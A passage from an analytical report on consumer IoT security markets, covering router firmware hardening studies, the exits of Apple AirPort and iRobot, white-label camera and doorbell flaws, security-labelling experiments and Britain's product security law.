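Phone makers began promising longer support around the time the rule arrived, despite its loose wording. ITdaily reports that most new phones now come with six or seven years of security updates, and that makers made this change because they expected the phones to still be on sale when the rule took effect. Google announced its seven-year promise in October 2023, less than two months after the EU published the regulation, and Samsung followed three months later. Both promises apply worldwide.

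This makes the rule's effect hard to measure, because phones sold elsewhere no longer provide an unaffected comparison group. The rule also can't explain every longer promise, because Google and Samsung had already lengthened theirs before the EU adopted it. Competition between them is at least as plausible a cause. The Moto G17 is clearer evidence that the rule affects cheap phones, because Motorola promises five years of updates for it in Europe, which is more than the company had been offering. Motorola may have had other reasons, though.

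A maker can also extend support for its expensive phones but not for its cheapest ones, which determine the quality floor. *Security Evaluation of Android apps in budget African Mobile Devices* (2025) examined phones costing less than $100 from Tecno, Infinix and itel, three popular brands in Africa. All of them run Android Go, a lighter version of Android whose phones typically get fewer updates and a shorter support period. Android Go is safer in one way, because it removes a permission that malicious apps have often abused. Acar and colleagues found a similar gap in updates within a single brand. Oppo's phones received about 3 to 5 updates over their lifetimes in countries such as Nigeria and Egypt, and 10 or more in Italy, France, Japan and India. That gap existed long before the seven-year promises, and a promise that covers only a maker's top models doesn't close it.

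## Home routers and robot vacuums after premium makers left

People may not think about their router for years, so a router maker that neglects security updates has less reason than a phone maker to fear losing customers. Cisco, which makes networking equipment for businesses, left the home-router market in 2013 when it sold its Linksys brand to Belkin, and Apple left in 2018 when it stopped making AirPort routers. iRobot, the company behind the Roomba robot vacuum, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and now belongs to the Chinese company that builds its machines.

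Researchers have studied the security of the remaining makers' routers in some detail. They know much less about how secure the departed companies' products were, so it is unclear whether any of those companies led on security.

### The end of AirPort

Apple announced on 26 April 2018 that it would sell its remaining AirPort routers and make no more. Bloomberg's *Apple Officially Discontinues its AirPort Wireless Routers* (2018) described them as a slim part of Apple's revenue. Apple had stopped competing earlier. According to MacRumors' *Apple Officially Discontinues AirPort Wireless Router Lineup* (2018), it last updated the products in 2012 and 2013, and by late 2016 it had reportedly moved the engineers to other work. A rival that planned to relax its safety standards once Apple was gone could have done so in any of those years, so a before-and-after test centred on April 2018 would miss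 part of the effect.

Engadget's *Apple discontinues its AirPort WiFi routers* reports that Apple promised to keep fixing bugs and vulnerabilities, so existing owners did not lose support at once. Nobody appears to have published figures on which routers later buyers chose. Some probably chose Linksys, because Apple had begun selling the Linksys Velop in its own shops in January 2018. Others may have bought from Netgear or D-Link, or used the router that came with their internet service.

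There is also no good evidence that AirPort was the most secure router on the market. Apple has a strong reputation for security, but the large studies of router software that name manufacturers don't include AirPort.

### How researchers measure a router's defences

These studies mostly measure hardening. Many of the attacks it guards against exploit programs that set aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data and don't check how much arrives. An attacker sends too much, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, including the address of the code the program will run next.

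Several standard features make this harder. A stack canary is a secret value next to that address, and the program stops if the value has changed. A non-executable stack prevents the processor from running code where the attacker's data lands. Position-independent code can load at a random place in memory, so an attacker can't easily predict where useful pieces of it will be. Relocation read-only, or RELRO, prevents changes to the table that a program uses to find functions in other files.

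Anyone can download a maker's *firmware*, the software that runs a device, and count how many of its programs use each feature. Old versions can be checked the same way, so before-and-after comparisons are possible. The features date from 2003 to 2005 and come free with the usual tools for building Linux software, but they slow a device down a little. In *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996*, Yu, Del Nin and colleagues tested these four and a fifth, which replaces risky copying functions with safer ones. On a small computer, all five together made programs about 11% slower and 17% larger.

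### Fifteen years without improvement

Before its best-known study, the Cyber Independent Testing Lab (CITL), an American non-profit, found that none of 28 popular home routers had fully enabled the security protections that Linux offers, according to Naked Security's *Most home routers lack simple Linux OS hardening security*. In January 2019, it presented similar results for 1,000 home and commercial routers from 18 makers, according to The Parallax's *How Wi-Fi router security has deteriorated since 2003* (2019).

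CITL's larger study, published in August 2019, also covered other connected devices, such as cameras. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Security of IoT Devices* gives the sample as 1,294 products from 22 makers, with 4,956 firmware versions dating from March 2003 to January 2019. Decipher's *Data Shows IoT Security Is Moving Backward* reports that updates were more likely to remove hardening than to add it, with no positive trend over the 15 years. A 2017 Ubiquiti update for a wireless access point cut the share of programs with stack canaries from about 70% to almost none.

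Parker Thompson, CITL's lead engineer, suggested to Decipher that this might happen when a team adds useful code, finds that it won't build with a protection switched on, and switches the protection off. Few makers test for the loss, so it goes unnoticed. Boing Boing wrote in *Assessing the security of devices by measuring how many difficult things* (2019) that every maker's practices got worse, but CITL found only that none showed a positive trend.

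Nearly all of this data predates Apple's announcement, so it shows that router makers neglected hardening while AirPort was still on sale, but not what they did afterwards.

Yu and colleagues, one of whom worked at CITL, published a larger study in 2022. They collected 18,020 firmware images (each is one downloadable version) from 38 makers and could unpack 10,685 of them, which contained about 3 million programs. The table shows the share of programs with each protection for some of the makers best known for home routers and, for comparison, for Debian, a version of Linux for ordinary computers.

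| Maker | Stack canaries | RELRO | Non-executable stack | Position-independent code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVM | 81.5% | 89.4% | 95.6% | 90.8% |
| Netgear | 2.2% | 4.4% | 55.9% | 11.4% |
| ASUS | 1.3% | 1.4% | 46.8% | 8.3% |
| Linksys | 0.5% | 3.0% | 60.4% | 9.0% |
| TP-Link (English-language site) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% | 21.5% |
| D-Link | 0.4% | 0.4% | 30.4% | 9.1% |
| Belkin | 0.2% | 3.8% | 7.4% | 11.0% |
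| Debian | 85.3% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 94.0% |

AVM, the German maker of the Fritz!Box, is the leader by this measure, though its figures come from only 22 firmware images. The other makers use stack canaries so rarely that a decline could hardly show up there. A follower that protects 0.5% of its programs while the leader is present has almost nothing left to cut when the leader goes.

Linksys doesn't look like a leader in these figures, but they cover firmware from 2001 to 2021, which includes its years under both Cisco and Belkin. Its lead over Belkin on non-executable stacks, 60.4% compared with 7.4%, may be mostly due to hardware. About 90% of the Belkin images that Yu and colleagues unpacked were for MIPS processors, compared with half of the Linksys images, and Linux couldn't properly protect the stack on MIPS until 2016.

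### Why a device's score can fall when nobody removes anything

Yu and colleagues also compared the earliest and latest firmware of 699 devices. The share of programs with stack canaries fell on 121 devices, rose on 83 and stayed the same on 495. But when they followed about 280,000 individual programs from one version to the next, more gained stack canaries (438) than lost them (284).

One possible explanation is that updates added unprotected programs. Suppose a router's firmware has 100 programs, 30 of them with stack canaries, and an update adds 20 programs without any. The protected share falls from 30% to 25%, although no existing program lost its protection. The decline still matters to the owner, because the new programs give attackers more to work with. But it is better evidence of makers adding features carelessly than of makers deciding they could now get by with weaker security.

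The makers most likely to inherit customers showed no clear decline in the security protections of individual programs. Netgear added stack canaries to 387 programs and removed them from 49, but it made the stack executable in 218 and non-executable in only 164. TP-Link's English-language firmware barely changed. At Linksys, 171 programs gained a non-executable stack and none lost it.

Kernels, the core programs of operating systems, improved. Yu and colleagues looked at kernels that could have had a form of stack canary and found that 1 of 232 (0.4%) did in 2013 and 2014, 8 of 689 (1.2%) in 2015 and 2016, 56 of 1,177 (4.8%) in 2017 and 2018, and 80 of 682 (11.7%) in 2019 and 2020. The data cover many kinds of device and the mix of makers changes, but the rate kept rising after both Cisco and Apple had left, mainly because makers gradually moved to newer versions of Linux. The average kernel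 was still more than five years old when its maker built it into a product, and for Linksys the average was seven and a half years.

Competition between brands may matter less here than it did for software vendors, because many makers get the same weaknesses from the same suppliers. CITL found more than 3,700 identical programs in the products of at least two makers. Yu and colleagues found 690 firmware images built with Buildroot, a free tool that assembles a small Linux system, and 566 of them came from a 2012 or earlier version, before Buildroot fully supported stack canaries. A maker that reuses such code lacks that protection whether or not it has a safer rival. An improvement by a supplier could also reach many brands at once.

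### The German router reports

Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, examined router firmware two and four years after Apple's announcement. *Home Router Security Report 2020* (Weidenbach and vom Dorp, 2020) covered the newest firmware for 127 routers from ASUS, AVM, D-Link, Linksys, Netgear, TP-Link and Zyxel. *Home Router Security Report 2022* (vom Dorp and Helmke, 2022) covered the newest firmware for 122 routers from seven makers.

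| Measure | March 2020 | March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of the newest update | 378 days | 230 days |
| Age of the oldest | 1,969 days | 1,050 days |
| Routers with no update in the past year | 46 of 127 (36%) | 27 of 122 (22%) |
| Routers with passwords built into the firmware | 50 | 21 |
| Routers whose built-in passwords are easy to guess | 16 | 12 |

Updates became more recent, the opposite of what we would expect if safety standards were steadily falling. Some of this improvement may only reflect makers removing old models from their websites. Fewer routers had built-in passwords, possibly because of a European security specification whose first requirement is to avoid universal default passwords.

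Security hardening changed little. Two makers used RELRO on more of their routers than before, but more routers lacked a non-executable stack, probably because of their processors. Most makers now issued updates fairly often, but two still had a typical update age of more than 500 days, so the improved average did not help their buyers.

Price doesn't fully explain the difference, because a cheap router can get prompt updates, at least while it is on sale. One router selling for less than €30 had received an update six days before vom Dorp and Helmke collected their data.

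The 2020 report names the makers, and AVM did better than the others on most measures. It was the only maker that published no private keys, the secrets that a device uses to prove its identity. The average firmware image contained almost five, and anyone who downloads the firmware can copy them. Weidenbach and vom Dorp found that AVM's programs widely replaced risky copying functions, but Yu and colleagues found this protection in 0.04% of them. Vom Dorp and Helmke dropped that measure because they couldn't confirm that the detection method was reliable.

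The 2020 report also found that the Linksys WRT54GL router had the oldest kernel, a version of Linux from 2002. Linksys introduced that model while Cisco owned it, so Cisco and the brand's later owner share responsibility for leaving it on such old software. Weidenbach and vom Dorp matched 579 serious known flaws to this kernel. That figure is probably too high, because they counted every flaw listed for the version, including flaws in parts that the router may not use. The 2022 report changed the method for this reason, so its kernel flaw counts aren't comparable with those of 2020.

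The 2022 report replaces makers' names with random letters, so readers can't follow a brand from one report to the next. It also excludes the routers that internet providers supply. One maker complained that this left out more than half of the German market. If many AirPort owners moved to their provider's router, neither report covers the routers they now use.

### Counting known flaws

Other studies count known flaws in the third-party code that makers reuse. *One Bad Apple Spoils the Barrel* (2022) found that routers were the most vulnerable of the four device types it compared, with more than one critical flaw per firmware image on average. Xiaomi's firmware averaged nearly three.

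*AutoFirm* (2024) found the most known flaws in TP-Link firmware, with 1,776 across 448 images. Ubiquiti had fewer in total, 1,691 across 369 images, but more per image, about 4.6 compared with about 4.0 for TP-Link. Totals like these make popular brands with many products look worse than they are, and they would do the same to a follower that launched more models after a leader left.

HKCERT's *Nine WiFi routers used by millions were vulnerable to 226 flaws* reports that the security company IoT Inspector and the magazine *CHIP* also found flaws in all nine individual routers they tested with the latest firmware. A TP-Link model had the most potential flaws, with 32, and a Synology model had 30. The other seven averaged about 23, so the gap between the worst products and the rest was modest.

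None of these studies measures the same makers by the same method before and after an exit. The router evidence suggests that most brands had weak protections both before and after Apple left, though their updates became somewhat more frequent.

### The American ban on foreign-made routers

On 23 March 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added all foreign-made consumer routers to its "Covered List" of equipment that it considers a threat to national security, following a decision by a group of government agencies. The FCC has to authorise most radio equipment before companies can sell it, and new models of these routers can't get authorisation unless the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security grants a conditional approval.

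Inside Global Tech's *FCC Adds Routers Produced in a Foreign Country to Its Covered List* (2026) gives two official reasons for the listing, a vulnerable supply chain and a cybersecurity risk to infrastructure and people. In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Adds Foreign-Made Consumer Routers to Covered List* adds that the FCC linked foreign-made routers to recent cyberattacks. That link is weak evidence that foreign-made routers are less secure, because nearly all consumer routers come from abroad (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers*, 2026). Nearly all attacked routers would therefore be foreign-made even if American ones were just as easy to attack.

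The rule is based on origin, not on any security measurement. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) notes that it applies based on where a router is produced, regardless of who makes it. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that "production" includes any major stage of development or manufacturing. An AVM router made in Germany would need the same special approval as the least secure router made anywhere else outside the United States. A brand's nationality is also a poor guide to how well its routers are secured. Netgear and Linksys, both American brands, scored about as badly as TP-Link, which began in China.

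The FCC's rule on foreign-made consumer routers could keep less secure products on sale for longer. According to *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List* (2026), models that already have authorisation keep it, but makers generally may not change them. A maker would probably need a hard-to-get approval to move an old design to a processor with better memory protection. A foreign company with a safer router would face the same barrier. The rule therefore makes it less likely that a new leader will replace a departed one in the United States.

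Software updates need an exception too. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers Made Outside the United States* says that makers may keep updating existing routers until 1 March 2027. If the FCC let that exception lapse, routers already in people's homes could stop getting fixes, and a researcher might mistake the effect of the rule for a decision by the makers to cut security.

### iRobot's bankruptcy

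iRobot filed for bankruptcy on 14 December 2025 after a planned sale to Amazon had failed. Amazon blamed regulators for the failure, after the European Union had signalled its objection. WBUR (2025) reported that the buyer would be Picea, iRobot's main contract manufacturer, which had already built and sold more than 20 million robot vacuums. Financier Worldwide's *iRobot files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy* (2026) attributes the collapse to Chinese competition and to American tariffs, which added $23 million to iRobot's costs in 2025. Court documents showed that it owed Picea almost $100 million.

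The sale closed on 23 January 2026, and Picea now owns all of the company. Roombas are still on sale, so this exit resembles a leader staying in the market under an owner who may invest less in security. Many customers had already left before the exit. *Robot Vacuums Undergo a Security Check*, a comparison of four expensive models by the German laboratory AV-TEST, reported that iRobot still held more than half of the world market at the time. Any harm from buyers moving to less secure brands would have begun years before the bankruptcy.

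The American government said in a filing that the sale of iRobot might pose a security risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roomba Maker Bankruptcy Deal May Pose Security Risk, US Says*. A robot vacuum can hold maps and pictures of a home, and a foreign owner of the company might gain access to them. iRobot (2026) responded to such worries by creating iRobot Safe, an American subsidiary to protect customers' data. That may limit who can see the data, but it is little evidence of whether attackers can break into the robots.

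There is no strong public evidence that iRobot was the most secure maker. AV-TEST examined iRobot's Roomba 980 alongside models from Dyson, Vorwerk and Xiaomi's Roborock, but a test of one old model doesn't show how the company's products compared with others in 2025. iRobot's privacy record was flawed. In 2022, journalists reported that photographs taken inside homes by test versions of its robots had ended up on social media.

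### The Korean test

The best comparison of robot vacuums comes from South Korea, where the Korea Consumer Agency and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) published results for six models in September 2025, shortly before iRobot's bankruptcy. Two came from the Korean companies Samsung and LG, and four from the Chinese companies Roborock, Ecovacs, Dreame and Narwal. Asia Business Daily's *Security Vulnerabilities Found in Cameras of Chinese Robot Vacuums* says the agencies checked 40 items, covering the mobile apps, the makers' update and privacy policies, and the devices.

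Narwal, Dreame and Ecovacs had serious flaws in their apps. The worst let an attacker remotely switch on the camera of Dreame's X50 Ultra, according to ChannelNews' *Robot Vacuums With Cameras Found Vulnerable to Hacking*. Samsung and LG received higher overall ratings, but the security of the firmware settings was generally inadequate on all six models, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Security flaws found in Ecovacs, Dreame robot vacuums*. Country of origin was an imperfect guide to security here too, since Roborock, the Chinese company that sells the most robot vacuums in Korea, was not among the three makers that the agencies singled out.

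Buyers had little chance of spotting the less secure robot vacuums. *‘Top tier’ security?* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025) found that makers had advertised Chinese models with slogans such as "Top-tier security" even though the test found serious flaws in them. The results didn't help the safer companies much at first. According to *Roborock's Throne Shaken* (Asia Business Daily), Samsung and LG together held about a quarter of the market and didn't gain share overall, despite the news about their competitors. Samsung grew in the middle price range while LG shrank. A few months is a short time to judge buyers' reactions, but this suggests that safer rivals put little pressure on the Chinese makers.

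The agencies had a clearer effect. They told the makers to fix the flaws, and KISA says the makers did. This is a reason to expect the next Chinese models to do better on the same items, regardless of what happened to iRobot.

Weak security among iRobot's competitors also predates its exit. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung and LG bet on security features to wrest robot vacuum market* mentions 2024 reports that hackers had broken into some Ecovacs vacuums. It also describes how Samsung and LG promoted security in 2026 to win customers from Chinese brands. Competing on security is the opposite of relaxing it after a rival fails, but the article links their strategy to worries about Chinese products, not to iRobot's bankruptcy.

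Less than a year has passed since the filing, too little time to judge the effect on security. Makers designed many of the robots now on sale before then, and no public test appears to have compared security before and after. American policy will complicate any later comparison, because the FCC has also acted against foreign-made robot vacuums. Makers that struggle to launch new models in the United States may fall behind on security there for reasons unrelated to competition. Consumer Reports asked 16 makers for their response, and the Consumer Technology Association, which represents the industry, argued that such policies should focus on genuine security risks.

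### What each exit can show

| Exit | Was the departing maker the safest? | Followers before the exit | Followers after the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco sells Linksys, 2013 | No evidence that it was | Weak hardening | Still weak, with newer kernels |
| Apple ends AirPort, 2018 | Not measured | Weak hardening | Little change in hardening, more recent updates by 2022 |
| iRobot passes to Picea, 2025–2026 | Not established | Serious flaws in three of six models tested | Too early to tell |

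The Linksys sale allows the longest comparison because makers' websites have kept firmware from before and after 2013. Yu and colleagues have released their data, so researchers could compare Linksys with Netgear and D-Link year by year. However, only 14 Linksys devices in their analysis had several usable firmware versions. The comparison would also mostly show what a new owner did to the brand, and less about how competitors responded, since Linksys kept selling routers.

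AirPort is the better case for studying how competitors behave, because the product really disappeared. But Apple withdrew gradually, over about five years, and the other makers already used so little hardening that they could hardly use less. Update frequency had more room to fall, but it rose between 2020 and 2022. A measurement from before 2016 by the same method would show whether it had fallen first.

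The Korean agencies tested robot vacuums three months before iRobot's filing, and they could check the same 40 items on each maker's next model. Samsung and LG would be an imperfect comparison group, and the agencies' own orders would explain some of the improvement at the Chinese makers. But if Dreame or Ecovacs fixed the flaws in 2025 and then let similar ones return in later models, that would be the first direct sign of falling standards in this market. Researchers would still have to show that iRobot's exit was the cause, and the agencies did not test iRobot's vacuums.

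## Cheap cameras and doorbells, and the British law on connected products

Cheap cameras and doorbells from different brands are often the same product. One factory designs the hardware and software, and many sellers put their own names on it. A design flaw reaches all of those sellers' customers, so someone who avoids one brand may buy the same flaw from another. A company that buyers have never heard of can therefore set the quality floor.

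The two best-known cases, from 2016 and 2024, show how weak security can be while better-known makers are still competing. Neither followed the exit of a safer maker. Britain has since tried setting minimum security duties for connected products by law.

### One design under many names

In October 2016, an attack on Dyn, a company that directs web browsers to the right servers, knocked Twitter, Netflix, Spotify and Reddit offline, according to IBTimes UK's *China's Hangzhou Xiongmai to recall devices in US*. At least part of the attack traffic came from Mirai, a *botnet*, or network of hijacked devices that attackers control together. Krebs on Security (2016), a security news site, reported that the hijacked devices were mainly video recorders and cameras with parts from Hangzhou Xiongmai Technology, a Chinese supplier.

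Flashpoint, the security company that traced the devices, found that a great many makers of video recorders bought parts from Xiongmai with the software already installed. That software accepted the username "root" and the password "xc3511", one of the combinations that Mirai tried. Changing the password in the device's settings didn't help because, as Krebs on Security explained, "xc3511" was permanently in the firmware and owners couldn't disable it.

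Xiongmai announced a recall of some products sold in the United States and promised a patch for those made before April 2015. It also said that the biggest problem was owners who hadn't changed their default passwords, but the devices had a password that owners couldn't change. Network Computing reported that security experts doubted a recall would help much, because the devices were "white label" goods, which an unbranded manufacturer makes for other companies. Someone whose camera carries a shop's name has no reason to think that a Xiongmai recall applies to it. Two years later, Krebs on Security (2018) described further flaws in the company's products. Among other things, an attacker could skip the login page on some devices by going straight to a page called "DVR.htm".

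In February 2024, Consumer Reports reported finding a dozen seemingly identical video doorbells under brand names including Eken and Tuck. All of them came from the Eken Group in Shenzhen and used the same app, Aiwit, according to CBS News' *Retailers including Amazon and Walmart are selling unsafe knockoff video doorbells*. WSLS's *Consumer Reports* (2024) lists more names for the same doorbells, including Fishbot, Rakeblue, Andoe and Luckwolf. Anyone who walked up to one could take it over in seconds and then view its pictures from thousands of miles away.

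These doorbells cost about $30, according to Tech Brew's *Widely available video doorbells could grant strangers easy access, report claims* (2024), and Amazon, Walmart, Sears, Shein and Temu all sold them. Amazon's listings showed more than 4,200 sales in January 2024. The same shops sold better-known doorbells, but that did not make Eken secure its own.

The shops' responses varied. *Some doorbell cameras sold on Amazon and other online sites* (AP, 2024) reports that Temu said it had removed Eken's doorbells. Large shops had sold the doorbells even though they lacked a visible FCC identification number, which technically made them illegal to distribute in the United States. Money Talks News reported that Eken promised to add the number. Eken later sent out a software update that fixed the flaws. In November 2024, the FCC proposed fining Eken about $735,000 over an invalid address for its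 American representative, not over the doorbells' security.

Removing a listing does little if the same doorbell is sold under a dozen names. No public test appears to have followed Eken's design across its brands since 2024, so it is unclear how many of them returned. Brand names can also disappear quickly. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) describes a connected device on Walmart's website from a brand called Teewix, whose own website sold trousers. After the research was finished, the listing disappeared and the Teewix website stopped loading.

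In the reputation model, selling under many names could weaken a factory's reasons to be careful. In the earlier example, a maker that would lose all its future business if exposed needed a margin of $3 per device to make $6 of yearly updates worth sending. If it instead sells under twelve equally popular names, and an exposure ruins only one of them, it risks a twelfth of its business. The necessary margin then rises to $36, which a $30 doorbell can't earn. Consumer Reports removed the protection of separate names when it noticed that the doorbells shared an app, which exposed the whole family at once.

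Cheap devices have supplied newer botnets too. In June 2025, the FBI warned about BadBox 2.0, a botnet made up largely of inexpensive Android devices such as TV boxes, projectors and digital picture frames. Some came with malicious software already installed, and others picked it up from apps required during set-up. A month later, Google sued the alleged operators and estimated that the botnet included more than 10 million devices. A safer competitor might shame a careless maker into choosing better passwords, but it would have little influence on anyone who makes money from the infection.

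### Whether buyers tolerate weak security or can't see it

Two experiments suggest that many buyers would pay for security if they could see how secure a product was, although both probably overstate how much they would pay. Better information might therefore lead some people not to buy an insecure $30 doorbell.

Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, recruited 3,000 British adults online and removed 82 who failed attention checks. Each participant made 20 imaginary shopping choices, 10 for each of two devices. The four devices in the study were a security camera, a smart TV, a thermostat and a wearable. Each choice offered three versions of a device, which differed in price, functions and whether they had a security label, and participants could also choose none. Each participant saw only one of seven labels. The instructions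 did not say that the study was about labels.

Better functions had the largest effect, making participants about 12 times as likely to choose a device. Labels that listed good features, such as a long period of security updates, made them over 5 times as likely, and a label with the top grade, A, about 3.6 times. For a camera, participants would have paid about £48 more for better functions and about the same for the best of the labels that listed features. Most of the other labels were worth less, on average 40% of the value of better functions, or roughly £19 for a camera. Participants valued a device with the worst grade, G, at £3 to £12 less than one with no label.

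The £48 estimate is somewhat uncertain because it extends the pattern beyond the prices that participants saw. The cameras in the experiment cost between £100 and £140, so nobody could choose to pay £48 more. Participants also didn't spend any money. Johnson and colleagues warned them that people tend to exaggerate in such studies, which may have reduced the problem but can't have removed it.

Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, gave people a reason to answer truthfully. Their 180 American participants believed that they could win a discount coupon for a forthcoming $60 device, either a smart speaker or a smoke detector. In each row of a list, they chose between a $35 coupon for a less secure version and a coupon for a more secure version, which shrank from $35 to $10 down the list. They knew that the researchers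 would pick one row at random and give them what they had chosen in it. (The device didn't exist, and everyone received $10 instead.)

Participants would pay about $12 more for automatic security updates than for no updates, and about the same premium for a changeable password over no access control. They would pay no more for a password with a second check than for a password alone, because they found the second check inconvenient. In a second phase, 50 people compared speakers with full labels covering five practices. They would pay $38.36 more for the best label than for the worst. Compared with no information, they would pay $33.63 more for the best label and $22.83 less for the worst.

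These amounts are inconsistent. If the best label is worth $33.63 more than no label, and the worst is worth $22.83 less, the gap between best and worst should be $56.46, not $38.36. The price list stopped at $45, which may have reduced the largest gap. The participants had also said they wanted such a device, and the second phase counted only those who understood every item on the labels. The direction of the results is more reliable than the dollar figures.

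The penalty for the worst label matters most for makers of cheap products. Fifteen of the 50 participants said they would assume an unlabelled speaker was much like others on the market. A maker with poor security therefore does better by leaving its product unlabelled, which is why Emami-Naeini and colleagues recommend compulsory labels. Even a compulsory label has to be easy to interpret. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, people were about twice as likely to choose a device whose label showed a short support period and data sharing as one with no label. The presence of a label seems to have reassured them, whereas a red G did not.

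Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence in device sales data. Their paper, *IoT Market Dynamics*, reports signs that good security and privacy raise sales when the device is affordable and buyers see the information where they shop, though the researchers couldn't establish what caused the extra sales. They also note that much of the harm from a hijacked device falls on strangers, as it did in the attack on Dyn, so even a fully informed buyer may pay too little for security.

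Real shoppers seldom have such information, and many think somebody has already checked the product. Britain's regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), surveys them regularly. Its *Delivery Report 2025/26* says that 71% of people agree that products sold in the UK are generally safe because of regulation, and that half think retailers would not risk their reputations by selling unsafe ones. On online marketplaces, buyers usually put price, convenience and reviews ahead of safety. They seem to believe a legal floor already protects them, so they see little need to compare products on safety.

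### What the British law requires

Part 1 of the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act took effect on 29 April 2024, along with detailed regulations, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains. It has three main requirements for consumer products that connect to the internet or to other devices:

- Devices may not share a default password. Each must have its own, or the owner must set one.
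- The maker must publish a way to report security flaws and say when the person reporting one can expect a reply and further news.
- The maker must publish the date until which the product will receive security updates.

The last rule sets no minimum support period. A maker can comply by publishing a one-year period, but it breaks the rule if it publishes no date, even if it provides updates for five years. The rule leaves it to buyers to act on the published period, although the experiments suggest that they may read a short one as a good sign.

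Importers and distributors also have duties, and a company that sells another firm's hardware under its own name counts as its manufacturer. This puts responsibility in the right place when many brands resell one design, provided that the brand still exists when the regulator takes action. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *SafeShark exposes alarming non-compliance rates in connected consumer devices*.

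The password rule would have banned Xiongmai's password "xc3511", which was the same on every device. It is less clear that the rule would have protected Eken's doorbells, because taking one over depended on reaching the device, not on guessing a shared password. None of the three duties targets malicious software already on a device when it leaves the factory, as with BadBox 2.0. The law therefore sets a minimum standard for only a few practices, and a product can comply and still be easy to attack.

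### The yearly survey of makers

The best long-term record of one of these practices is the annual survey by Panesar and colleagues, published by the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. They identify makers of connected products from the best-sellers at large shops around the world and check whether each maker has a public way for researchers to report a flaw.

| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
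|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of makers with a way to report flaws | 9.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 40.5% |

Whether the British law appears to have sped up this rise depends on the starting year. The share grew by about 4.4 points a year from 2018 to 2022 and about 4.5 points a year from 2022 to 2025, which suggests no change. But the researchers greatly enlarged their list of makers in 2023, which pulled the share down, and it has since grown by 8.3 points a year. The largest increase, 11.6 points, came between 2023 and 2024, as the law took effect.

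There is more direct evidence that the law influenced some makers. Several new policies mention the law by name, and others are in the legal section of a website, where a security researcher is unlikely to look. The number of makers that meet both parts of the British requirement, a policy and a timetable for replies, rose from 97 in 2024 to 136 in 2025.

The makers that the researchers added to the survey in 2025 lowered the overall share with a way to report flaws by almost 3 points. Only 16 of the 68 new makers (24%) had one, compared with 183 of the 423 (43%) that stayed in the survey. The established makers improved overall, as 24 gained a reporting policy and 5 lost one. Those 5 included Tefal, whose product manuals still printed a link that no longer worked.

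The survey doesn't record sales, so it can't separate large makers from small ones exactly. The shops' best-sellers are a reasonable substitute.

| Group, 2025 | Share with a way to report flaws |
|---|---|
| Makers of business devices (a separate list of 48) | 92% |
| Popular makers at six British shops | 86% |
| Popular makers at three American shops | 78% |
| Popular makers at five shops in the rest of Europe | 77% |
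| All 491 makers | 41% |
| Makers that mainly sell home-security devices | 33% |
| Makers new to the survey | 24% |

(The shop figures can count one maker several times because several shops sell its products.) Consumer Reports' American survey, *Who Ya' Gonna Call?*, fits this pattern, since 72% of 75 makers of popular devices had an easily found way to report a flaw. The quality floor concerns products that sell in volume, so by this measure it is higher than the headline figure of 41% suggests. But home-security makers do worse than average, and the survey doesn't include Eken, though its doorbells sold by the thousand.

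Comparing British shops with shops elsewhere is not a reliable test of the law. Between 2024 and 2025, the share rose from 73% to 86% in Britain, from 61% to 77% in the rest of Europe, and from 45% to 78% in America. Britain had the highest share in both years and the smallest rise. The smaller rise doesn't show that the law failed, because both measurements came after it took effect, and makers often use one policy worldwide, so the law can affect products in American shops too. The sampling also changed. The researchers counted 29 makers at Walmart in 2024 but only the top 15 in 2025, and a shorter list of best-sellers contains a higher proportion of big brands.

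In Britain, Currys, John Lewis and Argos reached 100% in 2025, while Amazon UK had the lowest share at 60%. The weakest makers seem to reach British buyers mainly through marketplaces, where anyone can sell.

Having a policy says little about whether a product is secure. Xiongmai now passes both parts of the British test, and so does TP-Link. AVM, which had by far the best hardening among the router makers, passes only one, because it publishes no timetable. Qardio, which made heart and blood-pressure monitors, passes both, although it stopped shipping products in 2024. Some makers also respond slowly to the reports they invite. Weber, a barbecue company that seems to have adopted a policy because of the British law, met the recommended response times for only 33% of reports, and the exercise-bike maker Peloton for 11%. (These times come from HackerOne, a company that handles such reports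 for makers.)

### Enforcement so far

Many products broke the law when it took effect. SafeShark checked 124 products within days and found that 92 did not comply, according to Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024). Only a quarter of the product websites gave an end date for security support. SafeShark sells compliance testing, so it has an interest in finding failures, and some makers may have needed only to add a sentence to a website. The government's own survey of makers, *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, received far fewer replies than expected, partly because contacts were hard to find. This suggests that some of these companies would be difficult to regulate.

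OPSS, which enforces the law, completed more than 100 product assessments in the year to March 2026, buying smart locks, plugs, thermostats and children's devices. It also checked more than 200 makers' policies for reporting flaws. When it found a failure, it helped the company correct it. OPSS gives no failure rate in its account of this work, but says it now has a clearer baseline for later action.

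None of the formal notices that OPSS published for April 2025 to March 2026 cited the product security law. They concerned goods such as safety glass, plywood, toys, doors, a network cable and foaming soap. Quiet correction can work well with a company that has a reputation and a British office, but it is unlikely to influence a seller that can close its account and return under a new name.

In the two-firm model of a legal floor, a mild standard is easy to enforce because a firm gains little by breaking it. Publishing an email address and a date is a very mild standard, yet nearly 60% of the makers in the survey still give people no way to report flaws. Some of them may not sell in Britain. The rest probably don't know about the rule or don't expect anyone to check.

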